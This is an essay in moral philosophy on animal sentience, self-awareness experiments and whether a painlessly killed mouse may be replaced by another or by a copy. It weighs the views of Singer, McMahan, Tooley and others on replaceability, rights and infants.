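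None of this is conclusive, since an engineer could build a robot that weighed heat against sugar. The evidence is stronger when an animal shows several such behaviours and its nervous system has some of the same working parts as ours. Such evidence makes sentience a realistic possibility in flies and bees. The 2024 New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, signed by many scientists and philosophers, describes the case for insects the same way. Mice share far more of our anatomy and respond to painkillers much as we do, so there is little serious doubt that they are sentient.

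These experiments provide almost no evidence about self-representation, but its simplest form occurs in flies. Tammo Krause and colleagues found in 2019 that flies reared in the dark overestimated their own size and tried to climb across gaps that were too wide for them. Flies learn their size from the way the scene shifts as they walk, and apparently remember it for life. This memory of their own body size is a kind of self-model. Whether it is a *conscious* one, as Metzinger requires, is as uncertain as whether flies are conscious at all.

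### Mirrors

Recognising oneself in a mirror is a more advanced ability. In Gordon Gallup's test, introduced in 1970, a researcher marks an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror, then watches whether it uses the mirror to inspect or remove the mark. Rowlands notes that chimpanzees and orangutans regularly pass, as do children from about 18 to 24 months. Gorillas often struggle, probably because they treat eye contact as a threat and avoid looking at each other's faces.

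The most surprising candidate is the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish. Masanori Kohda and colleagues reported in 2019 that three of four wrasse scraped their throats after seeing a brown mark there in a mirror. Critics replied that the sample was tiny, and that a fish that spends its life looking for parasites might react to anything resembling one. In 2022 the team reported that 17 of 18 fish had scraped at brown marks and none had scraped at green or blue ones. They took this to mean the fish cared only about marks that looked like parasites, which fits both their explanation and the critics'.

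In a more informative experiment in 2023, wrasse that had become used to mirrors attacked photographs of strangers but not of themselves. Most of those shown a photograph of themselves with a mark on the throat then scraped their own throats. This is fairly good evidence that a wrasse can recognise its own appearance, but it is not evidence that the fish thinks of itself as having a past or a future.

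In 2023, Jun Yokose and colleagues reported a version of the test with mice. Black mice with a large spot of white ink on their foreheads groomed the spot more when they had a mirror, but only if they were used to mirrors and had grown up with other black mice. Neither small spots nor black ink had this effect, and the mice seemed to need to feel the ink as well as see it. The result is evidence that mice are aware of their bodies and have some ability to match a reflection to them, though the researchers did not claim that the mice knew who they were.

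Rowlands argues that all these mirror experiments test for reflective self-awareness, so an animal that fails may still feel its pains as its own. For the same reason, passing does not mean that a wrasse has more to lose by dying than a mouse that fails.

### Breakfast tomorrow

Evidence of memory and planning bears more directly on how much an animal loses, at least for those who agree with McMahan that ties to the future matter. The best-known experiments involve scrub jays, which hide food and come back for it. Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson reported in 1998 that jays remembered what they had hidden, where and how long ago. The birds preferred worms to peanuts, and searched for the worms first if they had hidden them four hours earlier. After five days, birds that had learned that worms rot searched for the peanuts instead. The researchers had removed the food, so the birds could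 not be following the smell.

Clayton and Dickinson called a jay's memory of hiding a worm "episodic-like" because nobody can tell whether the jay relives the event. It may only know the facts, as a person can know they were born on a Tuesday without remembering it.

In 2007 Caroline Raby, Clayton and colleagues tested planning in eight jays. Each bird spent three mornings shut in a room where it got breakfast and three in a room where it got none. One evening the researchers unexpectedly let the birds hide pine nuts in either room. The jays put about three times as many in the room without breakfast as in the other. In a second experiment, one room always served peanuts and the other dog biscuits, and the birds tended to stock each room with the food it lacked.

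This looks like preparing for tomorrow, and the birds were not just repeating something that had worked before. But the psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis objected that jays might have an inborn tendency to store food where they have been hungry and to spread different foods around, without imagining themselves there the next day. If the jays were in fact planning, they can represent their own needs about twelve hours ahead. That supports a sense of the near future, but nothing like a conception of a whole life.

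There is no equally good experiment with mice, but there is a relevant one with rats. In 2023 Chongxi Lai and colleagues connected a virtual-reality system to the rats' hippocampus, the part of the brain that maps places. The rats learned to move through the virtual world by activating the brain patterns for places they were not in. They could evidently think of a distant place and keep it in mind for several seconds. This resembles imagination, but a rat could represent a place without representing its future self there.

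These results give some confidence that the mouse in the cage is aware of its body, and less confidence that it has memories and short-range expectations. They give no reason to think it has any idea of its 500 days. This is consistent with the small but uncertain connection to its future assumed in the earlier calculations.

### Understanding death

Some animals may understand death without being able to think about their own. In work published since her reply to Rowlands, Monsó proposes a minimal concept of death. An animal has this concept if it can grasp that a dead individual no longer does what living members of its kind do, and that this will not change. It does not need to know that all animals die, or that it will die itself.

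An animal can react to corpses without understanding death. Ants carry their dead out of the nest, but they also carry out live nestmates dabbed with oleic acid, a chemical that corpses give off. Monsó thinks predators are better candidates for understanding death, because they have many chances to learn the difference between prey that has stopped moving and prey that will never move again. She points to opossums, which play dead with a drooping tongue, a slowed heartbeat and a foul smell. Such an elaborate display would be hard to explain unless it fooled animals that had some idea of what a dead opossum is like.

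Monsó's argument is ingenious, but a predator might just find the display disgusting. Even if she is right, an animal with this concept may know only that *others* die, so the concept doesn't require the animal to represent itself.

### Multiplying chances by losses

Someone who has to decide whether to switch on the device cannot wait for philosophers and biologists to settle all this. One method is to multiply:

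**expected loss = chance that the creature is sentient × what it loses if it is**

Suppose the chance is 0.95 for the mouse and 0.2 for a fruit fly. Suppose also that the fly has 30 days left, each worth a tenth as much as one of the mouse's days if the fly can feel. The last column applies McMahan's account, with a connection to the future of 0.1 for the mouse and 0.05 for the fly. All these figures are invented.

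| | Chance of sentience | Loss if sentient | Expected loss | Expected loss, reduced for weak connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.95 | 500 | 475 | 47.5 |
| Fly | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.03 |

Destroying the mouse is as bad in expectation as destroying about 790 flies on the plain deprivation account, or about 1,580 on McMahan's. One fly hardly matters on either account, but a laboratory that throws out 10,000 flies has caused an expected loss of 6,000 units, as much as killing a dozen mice. The evidence cannot yet settle the disagreement over how likely flies are to be sentient. If the chance were 0.02 instead of 0.2, the expected loss would fall to 600 units.

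We can add other uncertainties in the same way. If there is a 0.8 chance that the copy in case C fails to preserve what the mouse had at stake, the expected loss there is 0.95 × 0.8 × 500, or 380 units. This works for doubts about facts but less well for doubts about ethics, because an Epicurean and a deprivation theorist do not agree on a unit for comparing their answers.

The method also assumes that the days would be good. If a fly's life contains more misery than pleasure, a higher chance of sentience makes destroying it more beneficial to the fly. Even people find it hard to rate their own days, and we can't ask a mouse to rate its days. Metzinger describes a small pilot study in which philosophy students received messages at random times for a week and decided whether they would relive the moment just before each one. They said yes about 31 per cent of the time, which surprised them.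 He stresses that the sample was not representative, and a moment that someone would not repeat may still be better than nothing.

Multiplying small chances of sentience by large populations also causes problems. If we give each bacterium a one-in-a-million chance of sentience, there are enough bacteria to outweigh every mouse and human alive. Most people would take that as a reason to distrust the calculation rather than to start protecting bacteria. Birch avoids the problem by asking only whether sentience is a realistic possibility, and leaves it to panels of citizens to decide which precautions are proportionate. That seems wiser for making laws, although the panels will still have to weigh flies against mice.

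An expected loss is also not one that any individual suffers, since the fly loses either three units or nothing, never 0.6. This matters little when we are trying to do as little damage as possible, but it matters more for duties to individuals. A hunter who fires at movement in a bush, knowing there is a one-in-twenty chance that it comes from a person, acts wrongly even if he hits a deer. The venison would not excuse him, even if it were worth more than 0.05 times the value of a human life. If a mouse or a fly has a right not to be killed, the chance that it is sentient may likewise be a reason not to take the risk.

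## Is it wrong to destroy a creature if an equal one takes its place?

In case B the device destroys the mouse, and the owner then creates a different mouse with 500 equally good days ahead of it. This doesn't benefit the mouse that died. But people often accept that one creature may lose something if another gains enough, and here the new mouse gains a whole life.

### The pig's interest in bacon

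The British essayist Leslie Stephen wrote in 1896 that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon", because hardly anyone would breed pigs without that demand. In *Taking Life*, Singer (2011) treats this remark as an early version of what he calls the replaceability argument, and notes that the food writer Michael Pollan has revived it.

Delon, in *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry*, distinguishes two ways a good life might make up for an early death. In one, the good life is the pig's own. R. M. Hare argued along these lines, saying he would prefer the life of a trout on a small English fish farm to that of almost any wild fish, and to never existing. But giving a creature a life does not entitle anyone to end it. A philosopher commenting on Singer's chapter points out that people born into slavery also owed their existence to their parents'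 enslavement, and this was no reason to keep them as slaves.

Singer's replaceability thesis holds that creating an equally happy animal can make up for painlessly killing one that has no conception of its future.

Whether a utilitarian should accept this depends on whose welfare counts. On the "total" view, we should make the sum of welfare as large as possible, even by creating new beings. The newcomer's 500 units then cancel the 500 that the mouse loses. On the "prior existence" view, we should consider only beings that already exist or will exist whatever we decide. The newcomer exists only because of the owner's decision, so its welfare doesn't count in favour of that decision, and the killing is a loss of 500 units.

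Even on the total view, a new life can justify a killing only if it depends on that killing. Miguel, in *Against Animal Replaceability*, gives the example of a lynx that escaped from an animal park in Wales in 2017 and was shot dead. If another lynx had been born in the park that afternoon, its happy life would not have justified the shooting, because it would have been born anyway. Similarly, if the owner of the mouse has a spare cage, she can keep the mouse and create the newcomer too, for a total of 1,000 units. Case B is a true replacement only if she cannot have both. On farms, the obstacle to having both is usually money, since a farmer pays for the next animals by selling the last ones.

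Singer thinks the argument is of little use to most people who eat meat. It does not apply to factory farms, where the animals' lives seem to be more of a burden than a benefit to them. It also implies that more happy animals would be better, so perhaps we should clear away most human beings to make room for a much larger number of happy mice. If someone replies that happy people are worth more than happy mice, the argument no longer supports eating meat, because most farmland can support more people if we use it to grow crops.

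### Are people replaceable too?

The total view seems to imply that people are as replaceable as pigs are. Knutsson quotes the philosopher Dale Jamieson, who in 1984 described the objection that a utilitarian apparently cannot oppose painlessly killing everyone now alive, provided that equally happy people take their place.

Singer hoped to avoid this result by appealing to preferences. When he wrote *Practical Ethics*, which contains his chapter, he was a preference utilitarian, someone who thinks we should satisfy preferences as far as possible. Most people strongly prefer to go on living, and killing them frustrates that preference. An animal with no conception of its future has no such preference.

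The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that if other people's preferences can outweigh a man's desire to live, new preferences created to replace that desire should be able to outweigh it too. On this reasoning, we could kill the man, create another with an equally strong desire to live, and satisfy that desire instead.

Singer replied that creating a desire and then satisfying it achieves nothing in itself. We don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water to drink. We may go for a walk to work up an appetite for dinner, but only because we already want the pleasure of eating when hungry. He compared a new desire to a debit in a ledger, and satisfying the desire only cancels the debit. Creating a new person and satisfying their desires therefore only brings the account back to zero, so it cannot make up for the frustrated desire of the man we killed.

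This "debit view" also explains why it seems wrong to have a child who will be miserable but not obligatory to have one who will be happy. But it implies that it would have been better if none of us had been born, because everybody dies with some desires unsatisfied. Singer finds it obvious that a universe with several billion people who lead rich and loving lives, but cannot satisfy every desire, is better than one without any sentient life. To explain why, he adds a kind of value that does not depend on preferences and might include pleasure, friendship and knowledge.

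McMahan thinks the debit view is untenable. It fits thirst, which we want to satisfy only if we are going to be alive, but not categorical desires, which give us a reason to stay alive. We are born without categorical desires, and acquire and satisfy them as we grow up. If satisfying them only returned us to where we started, nothing could ever be positively good for us as far as our desires were concerned. He quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that going without some of the things one wants is an indispensable part of happiness.

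Adding another kind of value brings back the original problem. Suppose a child's life would contain 1,000 units of goods such as pleasure and friendship, and frustrated desires that count as minus 100. Singer wants to say that the parents may have this child, so the 1,000 must be able to outweigh the 100. Now suppose that a man's desire to go on living counts for 9,000. Creating eleven such children would add 9,900 on balance, which outweighs his desire. Singer could avoid this by holding that no amount of the other value can outweigh a frustrated desire, but then it would be wrong to have even one child. I think McMahan is right that the theory cannot solve this problem.

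Singer has since given up preference utilitarianism for hedonism. Delon reports that Singer now has to accept that people are replaceable in principle, though less easily than animals, because their lives are richer and killing them has more side effects, mainly other people's grief and fear. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, also thought that the main reason against murder was the terror it would cause among everyone else. Zuolo (2016), in *What's the Point of Self-consciousness?*, objects that neither version of Singer's theory can rule out killing people in secret.

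### Two pregnancies

Singer also defends replaceability with an example from Parfit. A woman who is three months pregnant learns that her child will have a significant disability unless she takes a harmless pill. Another woman, who is not yet pregnant, learns that any child she conceives now will have the same disability, but that if she waits three months her child will not. A life with the disability would still be worth living. The first woman doesn't take the pill, and the second doesn't wait.

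Both women seem to have acted equally wrongly, but only the first made her child worse off. If the second woman had waited, she would have had a different child, from a different egg and sperm, so the child she did have cannot complain that he could have been born without the disability. Parfit calls this the Non-Identity Problem. It seems we have to consider the child she could have had instead to explain what she did wrong. Singer concludes that the welfare of possible beings matters, and that this brings us a step closer to accepting replaceability.

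McMahan replies that the step is in the wrong direction. In each woman's choice, one child will exist whatever she does. If the owner leaves the mouse alone, there will be one mouse, and if she replaces it there will have been two. He brings out the difference with a pair of choices:

- We can save a 60-year-old, who will then live to 80, or we can cause a person who will live to 80 to exist instead of a different person who will live to 60.
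- We can save a 20-year-old, who will then live to 80, or we can cause an additional person to exist who will live to 60.

Parfit thought the two reasons in the first choice were equally strong. In the second, the options also provide equal amounts of good life, 60 years each, but creating somebody hardly seems as important as saving the 20-year-old, and Parfit never claimed it was.

Singer might object that the 20-year-old wants to go on living, so this example doesn't apply to animals without that desire. But the same judgement seems right about kittens. If a charity could afford either to cure a stray kitten or to pay a breeder for one extra kitten, it would cure the stray.

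McMahan also finds that Parfit's view conflicts with the view Singer used it to support. Parfit holds that the reason to benefit an existing person is no stronger than the reason to create a better-off person instead of somebody else. Singer holds that it is stronger if the existing person wants the benefit.

### Two attempts to block the argument

The philosopher Tatjana Višak argues in *Killing Happy Animals* that utilitarians can avoid replaceability by adopting the prior existence view. According to Delon, supporters of this approach think we ought to make existing animals happy rather than create as many happy animals as possible. An animal that never exists has no welfare, so nobody misses out if the owner doesn't create a replacement.

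This gives the right answer about the stray kitten. But suppose a breeder is deciding whether to create a strain of mice that will be in constant pain. If he doesn't, none of these mice will exist, so the view seems to give him no reason to refrain. Once they are born he ought to relieve their suffering, but by then it may be impossible. McMahan rejects the view for this reason. Delon mentions that Višak draws on wider versions of the view, which might solve the problem by allowing that a life can be bad for an animal even if never existing would not have been better for it. But if a bad life counts against creating an animal, we need to explain why a good life does not count in favour. If it does, we have to include the newcomer's 500 days in the calculation after all.

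Miguel accepts that new lives count and tries to show that they are not consequences of the killing. He proposes that the consequences of a series of actions are never consequences of any single action in the series. To replace a killed pig, someone also has to breed from the remaining pigs and look after the piglets. So the new pig's happy life results from the series and cannot justify the killing.

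Miguel has a reason for this proposal besides wanting to protect pigs. Suppose you save a man from drowning, and a stranger has decided to murder somebody if you succeed. It would be odd if the stranger's decision made your rescue wrong. On Miguel's proposal it doesn't, because the murder victim's death results from the stranger's action as well as yours.

But the proposal rules out too much. Suppose a vet has to operate on a cat twice, and the first operation is painful and useless without the second. The cat's recovery results from both operations, so on Miguel's proposal it is not a consequence of the first, which therefore only hurts the cat. Yet the vet may clearly perform the first operation. Miguel could say that we should judge the two operations together, but then we should be able to judge killing and breeding together too. He recognises this difficulty and answers that he only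 meant to defend the standard form of utilitarianism, which judges actions one at a time, and that one wrong action might make a whole series wrong even if its overall results are good.

Another difficulty is that the device's owner could set it to destroy the mouse and create the newcomer at the press of one button. Miguel replies that somebody still had to set up the machine, so the newcomer's life results from a series of actions. But somebody also had to set up the part that destroys the mouse. By the same reasoning, the mouse's death is not a consequence of pressing the button either, so nothing is wrong with pressing it.

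### Putting a weight on the mouse's interest

McMahan accepts a weaker form of replaceability. He thinks there is an impersonal reason to create an animal that will have a good life, but a stronger reason to satisfy the interests of an animal that already exists. On his account of interests, the mouse has an interest of only about 50 units in its 500 days, because it is weakly connected to its future. He does not say how much more an existing animal's interests count. If their weight is *w*, one unit of an existing animal's interest counts for as much as *w* units of impersonal good.

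If the mouse's interest is the only thing that counts against killing it, an equally happy newcomer outweighs the killing when

**50 × w < 500**, that is, when **w < 10**.

The same sum for the person who had 14,600 good days ahead gives a very different result:

| | Interest of the one killed | Impersonal value of an equal replacement | Replacement outweighs the killing if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 50 | 500 | w is below 10 |
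| Person | 11,680 | 14,600 | w is below 1.25 |

Any weight between 1.25 and 10 therefore gives McMahan the result he wants, that mice are replaceable one for one and people are not. If *w* is 3, for instance, the reason not to kill the mouse is worth 150 units, which is less than 500, and the reason not to kill the person is worth 35,040, which is more than 14,600.

However, three new people would together be worth 43,800, enough to outweigh the reason not to kill one. McMahan sees this problem and concludes that morality cannot consist only of weighing good results.

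The calculation also leaves something out. If 500 good days are an impersonal reason to create the newcomer, they ought to be an impersonal reason to keep the mouse as well, since days are worth no less for belonging to an animal that already exists. Counting them on both sides gives

**value of the newcomer's life > 500 + 50 × w**.

An equal replacement is now never enough, however small the weight. With *w* at 3, the newcomer would need more than 650 good days. This fits McMahan's main example, in which the replacement is better off. A pregnant woman learns that her foetus has an incurable condition that will make the child's life short and of low quality. Many people think this gives her a reason to have an abortion and conceive a different child.

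It fits less well with his claim about sick animals, that possible happiness is a reason to keep an animal alive only if the animal has a present interest in it. That claim is harder to maintain if possible happiness is a reason to create an animal that has no present interests. I think he should count the days on both sides, and then the killing in case B is not justified.

### When the replacement is a copy

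On the total view, whether the replacement is a stranger or an exact copy matters only to onlookers, such as an owner who would have grieved for the original.

On the prior existence view, the loss depends on whether the copy is the original mouse. If it is, nobody has lost anything. If the copy is a different mouse, it is another creature that owes its existence to the decision, so it does not offset the loss of 500 units.

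McMahan's approach has the odd result that replacing a healthy mouse with a happier, different mouse might justify destroying it, but replacing it with an exact copy never could. Suppose, as before, that a copy would preserve 15 units of the mouse's interest and lose the other 35. If we count the good days on both sides, the replacement has to be worth more than 500 + 35*w*. An exact copy has exactly 500 good days, so it can never be worth enough. A happier mouse might be, even if it isn't a copy.

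Copying makes the difficulty about people worse. Mark Bernstein, commenting on Singer's chapter, imagines a replacement who is virtually his clone, can come into existence only after his death, and will have more preferences satisfied than Bernstein would have had. He sees no principled reason for a preference utilitarian who holds the total view to object, unless Singer's reply to Hart succeeds. A hedonist has even less basis for objecting. If the device destroyed a man in his sleep and left a copy in his bed, his family would not grieve and his neighbours would not be afraid, so the killing would lack the side effects that were supposed to make it wrong.

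Singer also considers animals that are conscious but have no links between their experiences over time, so they wake up with no awareness of having existed before. He argues that if someone killed them in their sleep and created others to replace them, then from the perspective of their awareness this would be no different from falling asleep and waking up.

Real mice are not like this, since they wake up knowing where the food is. The argument's deeper problem is that in case B one mouse falls asleep and another wakes up, so neither experiences both. And if a creature were replaceable whenever nobody could notice the difference, a sleeping philosopher would be replaceable by her copy too.

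### Who has a right to go on living?

If weighing up good results cannot protect people, perhaps rights can. Tooley (1972), in *Abortion and Infanticide*, argues that a creature has a serious right to life only if it has the concept of a self that lasts through time and has experiences, and believes that it is such a self. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To have a right to something is for other people to have a duty not to deprive you of it if you want it.
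2. So you can have a right only to something that you are capable of wanting.
3. You cannot want to go on existing as a subject of experiences unless you have the concept of such a subject and believe that you are one.
4. So a creature without this concept has no right to go on existing.

A sleeping man does not want anything, and a depressed man may say he wants to die. Tooley therefore adds that we can also violate someone's right to a thing that he would want now if he were not temporarily unconscious, emotionally disturbed or conditioned not to want it. This addition does not protect the sleeping mouse, because it presumably lacks the concept even when awake.

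Most people think it monstrous to torture a newborn kitten for an hour but do not think it outrageous to kill one. Tooley thinks his theory explains this attitude. In his view, a kitten can have a right not to be tortured because it can want a sensation to stop without having any idea of itself. It has no right to life because, without that idea, it cannot want to continue existing.

But if a kitten can want a pain to stop, it can surely want a pleasant warmth to go on, and neither desire requires the kitten to have a concept of itself. By Tooley's reasoning, the kitten then has some claim to the warmth, and killing it takes the warmth away. The claim covers only the next few minutes, but it means he cannot separate torture from killing as sharply as he wants to.

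The second step of Tooley's argument is also doubtful. He considers a young child who inherits an estate but cannot yet understand what an estate is. He is inclined to say that she has no right to it now but will acquire one when she grows up. But if her guardian gambled the estate away while she was still a baby, most of us would say right away that he had robbed *her*.

Defenders of animal rights usually think that rights protect what is good for their holders, even if the holders cannot understand it. In *Animal Rights Without Liberation* (2012), Alasdair Cochrane argues that sentient animals have an interest in continuing to live which, though weaker than a person's, is normally enough to give them a right not to be killed. Tom Regan argued that every subject of a life has a value that does not depend on how much happiness its life contains, and he accused utilitarians of treating animals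 as mere receptacles for pleasure. On his view, if a mouse is a subject of a life, the happiness of its replacement could not justify killing it.

Christine Korsgaard, in *Fellow Creatures* (2018), reaches a similar conclusion from Kant's moral philosophy. She thinks people treat their own good as something that matters simply as creatures for whom things can be good or bad. Since a mouse is also such a creature, it is an end in itself, and what is good for it matters too. She also thinks that anything good must be good *for* someone. So it makes no sense to say that the 500 units the mouse lost have come back because a different mouse now enjoys 500.

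If I have to choose, I think the examples of the estate and the sick mouse favour these views over Tooley's. A vet who cures a mouse acts for the mouse's sake, although it could not have asked her to. If we can act for its sake without its understanding, we can presumably owe it something too.

McMahan's position lies between the two. He believes there are moral constraints against harming and killing that hold even when breaking them would have better results. On his view, these constraints keep three new people from outweighing one existing person. But he thinks they protect only individuals with a certain moral status, and that they are stronger for individuals with higher status, which depends on psychological capacities. A weak constraint might protect a mouse. If it were worth another 100 units, the newcomer in the earlier calculation would need more than 750 good days instead of 650.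 The constraint protecting a person would be so strong that replacement was never permissible in practice, although McMahan does not think any constraint is absolute.

Most people think mice have something like a right that is easily outweighed, though someone might object that such a right is hardly a right. They would let a laboratory kill a few mice to cure a serious disease, but not for fun. Regan would object to killing them even to cure the disease.

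### A nap in someone else's bed

Hare thought that wronging an animal must involve harming it. "If there is no harm, there is no wrong," he wrote. If he is right, anyone who believes the copy in case C preserves everything the mouse had at stake should conclude that the mouse was not wronged.

People can be wronged by things they never find out about. Healey (2017), in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, discusses an example from the philosopher Arthur Ripstein. While you are out, Ripstein lets himself into your home with burglar's keys that don't damage the lock, and naps in your bed. He brings a hairnet and lint-free pyjamas, and makes sure that everything is clean. You never find out. He has clearly wronged you, even though he has done you no harm.

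Explaining why is harder. The philosopher David Owens suggests that you have an interest in it being wrong for people to use your property without your consent. Healey replies that this explains nothing unless we can see how your life would go worse if such use weren't wrong. Otherwise, we could just as well say that you wrong a man on another continent by singing a nursery rhyme, because he has an interest in your not singing it.

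A more natural explanation is that it is your bed, so you get to decide who sleeps in it. This does not apply to the mouse, which has likes and dislikes but does not decide who may open its cage. If the boy next door sneaks in and strokes the mouse so gently that it doesn't wake, he may wrong the owner, but it is hard to see how he wrongs the mouse. Cochrane makes a similar but more general point about freedom. He thinks that animals do not form and revise their own plans for their lives, and so have no right to freedom for its own sake, only a right not to be confined in ways that make their lives worse.

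Healey's own proposal is more promising for the mouse. He borrows from T. M. Scanlon the idea that an act is wrong if any principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. You have interests in privacy and in controlling your own home, which give you good reason to reject a principle that lets strangers use your bed. A stranger who uses it wrongs you, even if he sets back none of those interests on this occasion. People can therefore fail to give you what they owe you without setting back the interests that help determine what they owe.

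This does not require the victim to have a will about how others treat it, only to have interests. The mouse cannot reject a principle itself, but a trustee could do so on its behalf, as Scanlon considered for animals. A trustee assessing the principle that anyone may destroy an animal if an exact copy takes its place would not know whether a copy preserves what the mouse has at stake. If she thought there was an 80 per cent chance that it does not, she would have an excellent reason to reject the principle. The technician who switches on the device would then wrong the mouse even if the copy did preserve everything the mouse had at stake.

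This conclusion depends on risk, and some people will doubt that imposing a risk wrongs anyone if no harm results. Suppose the technician presses the button without checking whether the device is plugged in, and it isn't, so the mouse sleeps on. The technician has certainly behaved badly, but I am less sure that she has wronged the mouse than I am that Ripstein wrongs the person whose bed he borrows.

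If we somehow became certain that copying preserves everything, the mouse's trustee would have no grounds left to object, and copying the mouse probably wouldn't wrong it. A woman in the same position could still refuse to be copied, as she could refuse a harmless injection, and copying her against her will would wrong her.

### Newborn infants

Newborn babies also have no concept of a lasting self, very weak ties to their future and no preference about whether another baby replaces them, so any argument that a mouse is replaceable for these reasons seems to apply to them too.

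Tooley thinks that a newborn baby has no more idea of a continuing self than a newborn kitten, and concludes that killing a baby shortly after birth must be morally acceptable. He compares people's horror at this idea to earlier generations' horror at masturbation, and suspects that it reflects a taboo. His theory may also require us to treat some animals much better, since he thinks it quite possible that adult cats, dogs and polar bears have the properties that give a creature a right to life.

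Singer extends his thesis to babies. McMahan does too, in principle, when the baby and its replacement cannot both live. He thinks the case is strongest when a congenital condition would make the baby's life unusually short or poor.

McMahan's numbers are more disturbing than his examples. Suppose a newborn has 80 years ahead of it, or 29,200 good days, and a connection of 0.01 to each of them. Its interest in its future is then 292 units. If only that interest counts against killing it, an equal replacement is enough whenever the weight on the interest, *w*, is below 100, so a baby is ten times easier to replace than an adult mouse. If the lost days count as well and *w* is 3, the replacement must have 876 more good days than the first baby would have had, so a baby who would live two and a half years longer would be enough. McMahan could appeal to constraints against killing, but he ties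 their strength to an individual's present capacities, and a newborn has few.

The obvious difference between a baby and a mouse is what the baby will become. Tooley tries to show that this potential is irrelevant by imagining an injection that would make a kitten grow into a cat with a human-like mind. He argues that it would not be seriously wrong to withhold the injection from a newborn kitten and kill it. He also holds that there is no moral difference between deliberately stopping a process and deliberately not starting it, if the motive is the same and neither takes much effort. So, he argues, it would not be seriously wrong to kill a kitten that had been injected by accident but had not yet begun to change. Since this kitten has the same potential as a baby, he concludes that potential does not give a baby a right to life either.

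The weak point is the claim that stopping a process and not starting it are equivalent. Tooley supports it with an example in which Jones wants Smith dead, and behaves equally badly whether he shoots Smith or gladly fails to warn him about a bomb. But Smith has a right to life in both versions, so the example cannot show that the two are equivalent when the right itself is in dispute. Harman's distinction between tearing up a cheque and making somebody deaf also counts against Tooley. Not giving a kitten the injection withholds a gift, whereas killing a kitten that has already had it takes away a future it was going to have.

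Potential may explain why babies are harder to replace than mice, but it would not protect the clones in one of Singer's examples. In it, parents can order a clone of each newborn child as a source of spare organs. Scientists genetically modify the clones so that their minds never develop beyond infancy. The clones live happily, like well-cared-for babies, until doctors kill them painlessly and use their hearts to prolong the lives of the people they were cloned from. The sale of the organs pays for the next generation of clones. Someone reasoning like Leslie Stephen could say that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for organs than the clones, because they would not exist without it.

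Almost everyone finds this appalling, and the clones' potential cannot be the reason, because they have none. Korsgaard argues that animals should not be compared with infants, because infancy is a stage of life, not a kind of creature. That is a fair point about ordinary babies, but the clones never leave that stage. Singer calls it speciesism to say that the clones matter more than mice simply because they are human, and it is not clear why species should matter so much when two creatures can think and feel the same things.

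The remaining option is to deny that persons or other animals are replaceable. Delon observes that most authors either accept that both are, as Singer now does, or deny that either is, as Višak does. Cochrane's theory protects the clones as well as mice, because both have good lives to lose. This seems to me the most convincing explanation of what is wrong with the organ farm, but it means that the owner in case B has no excuse.
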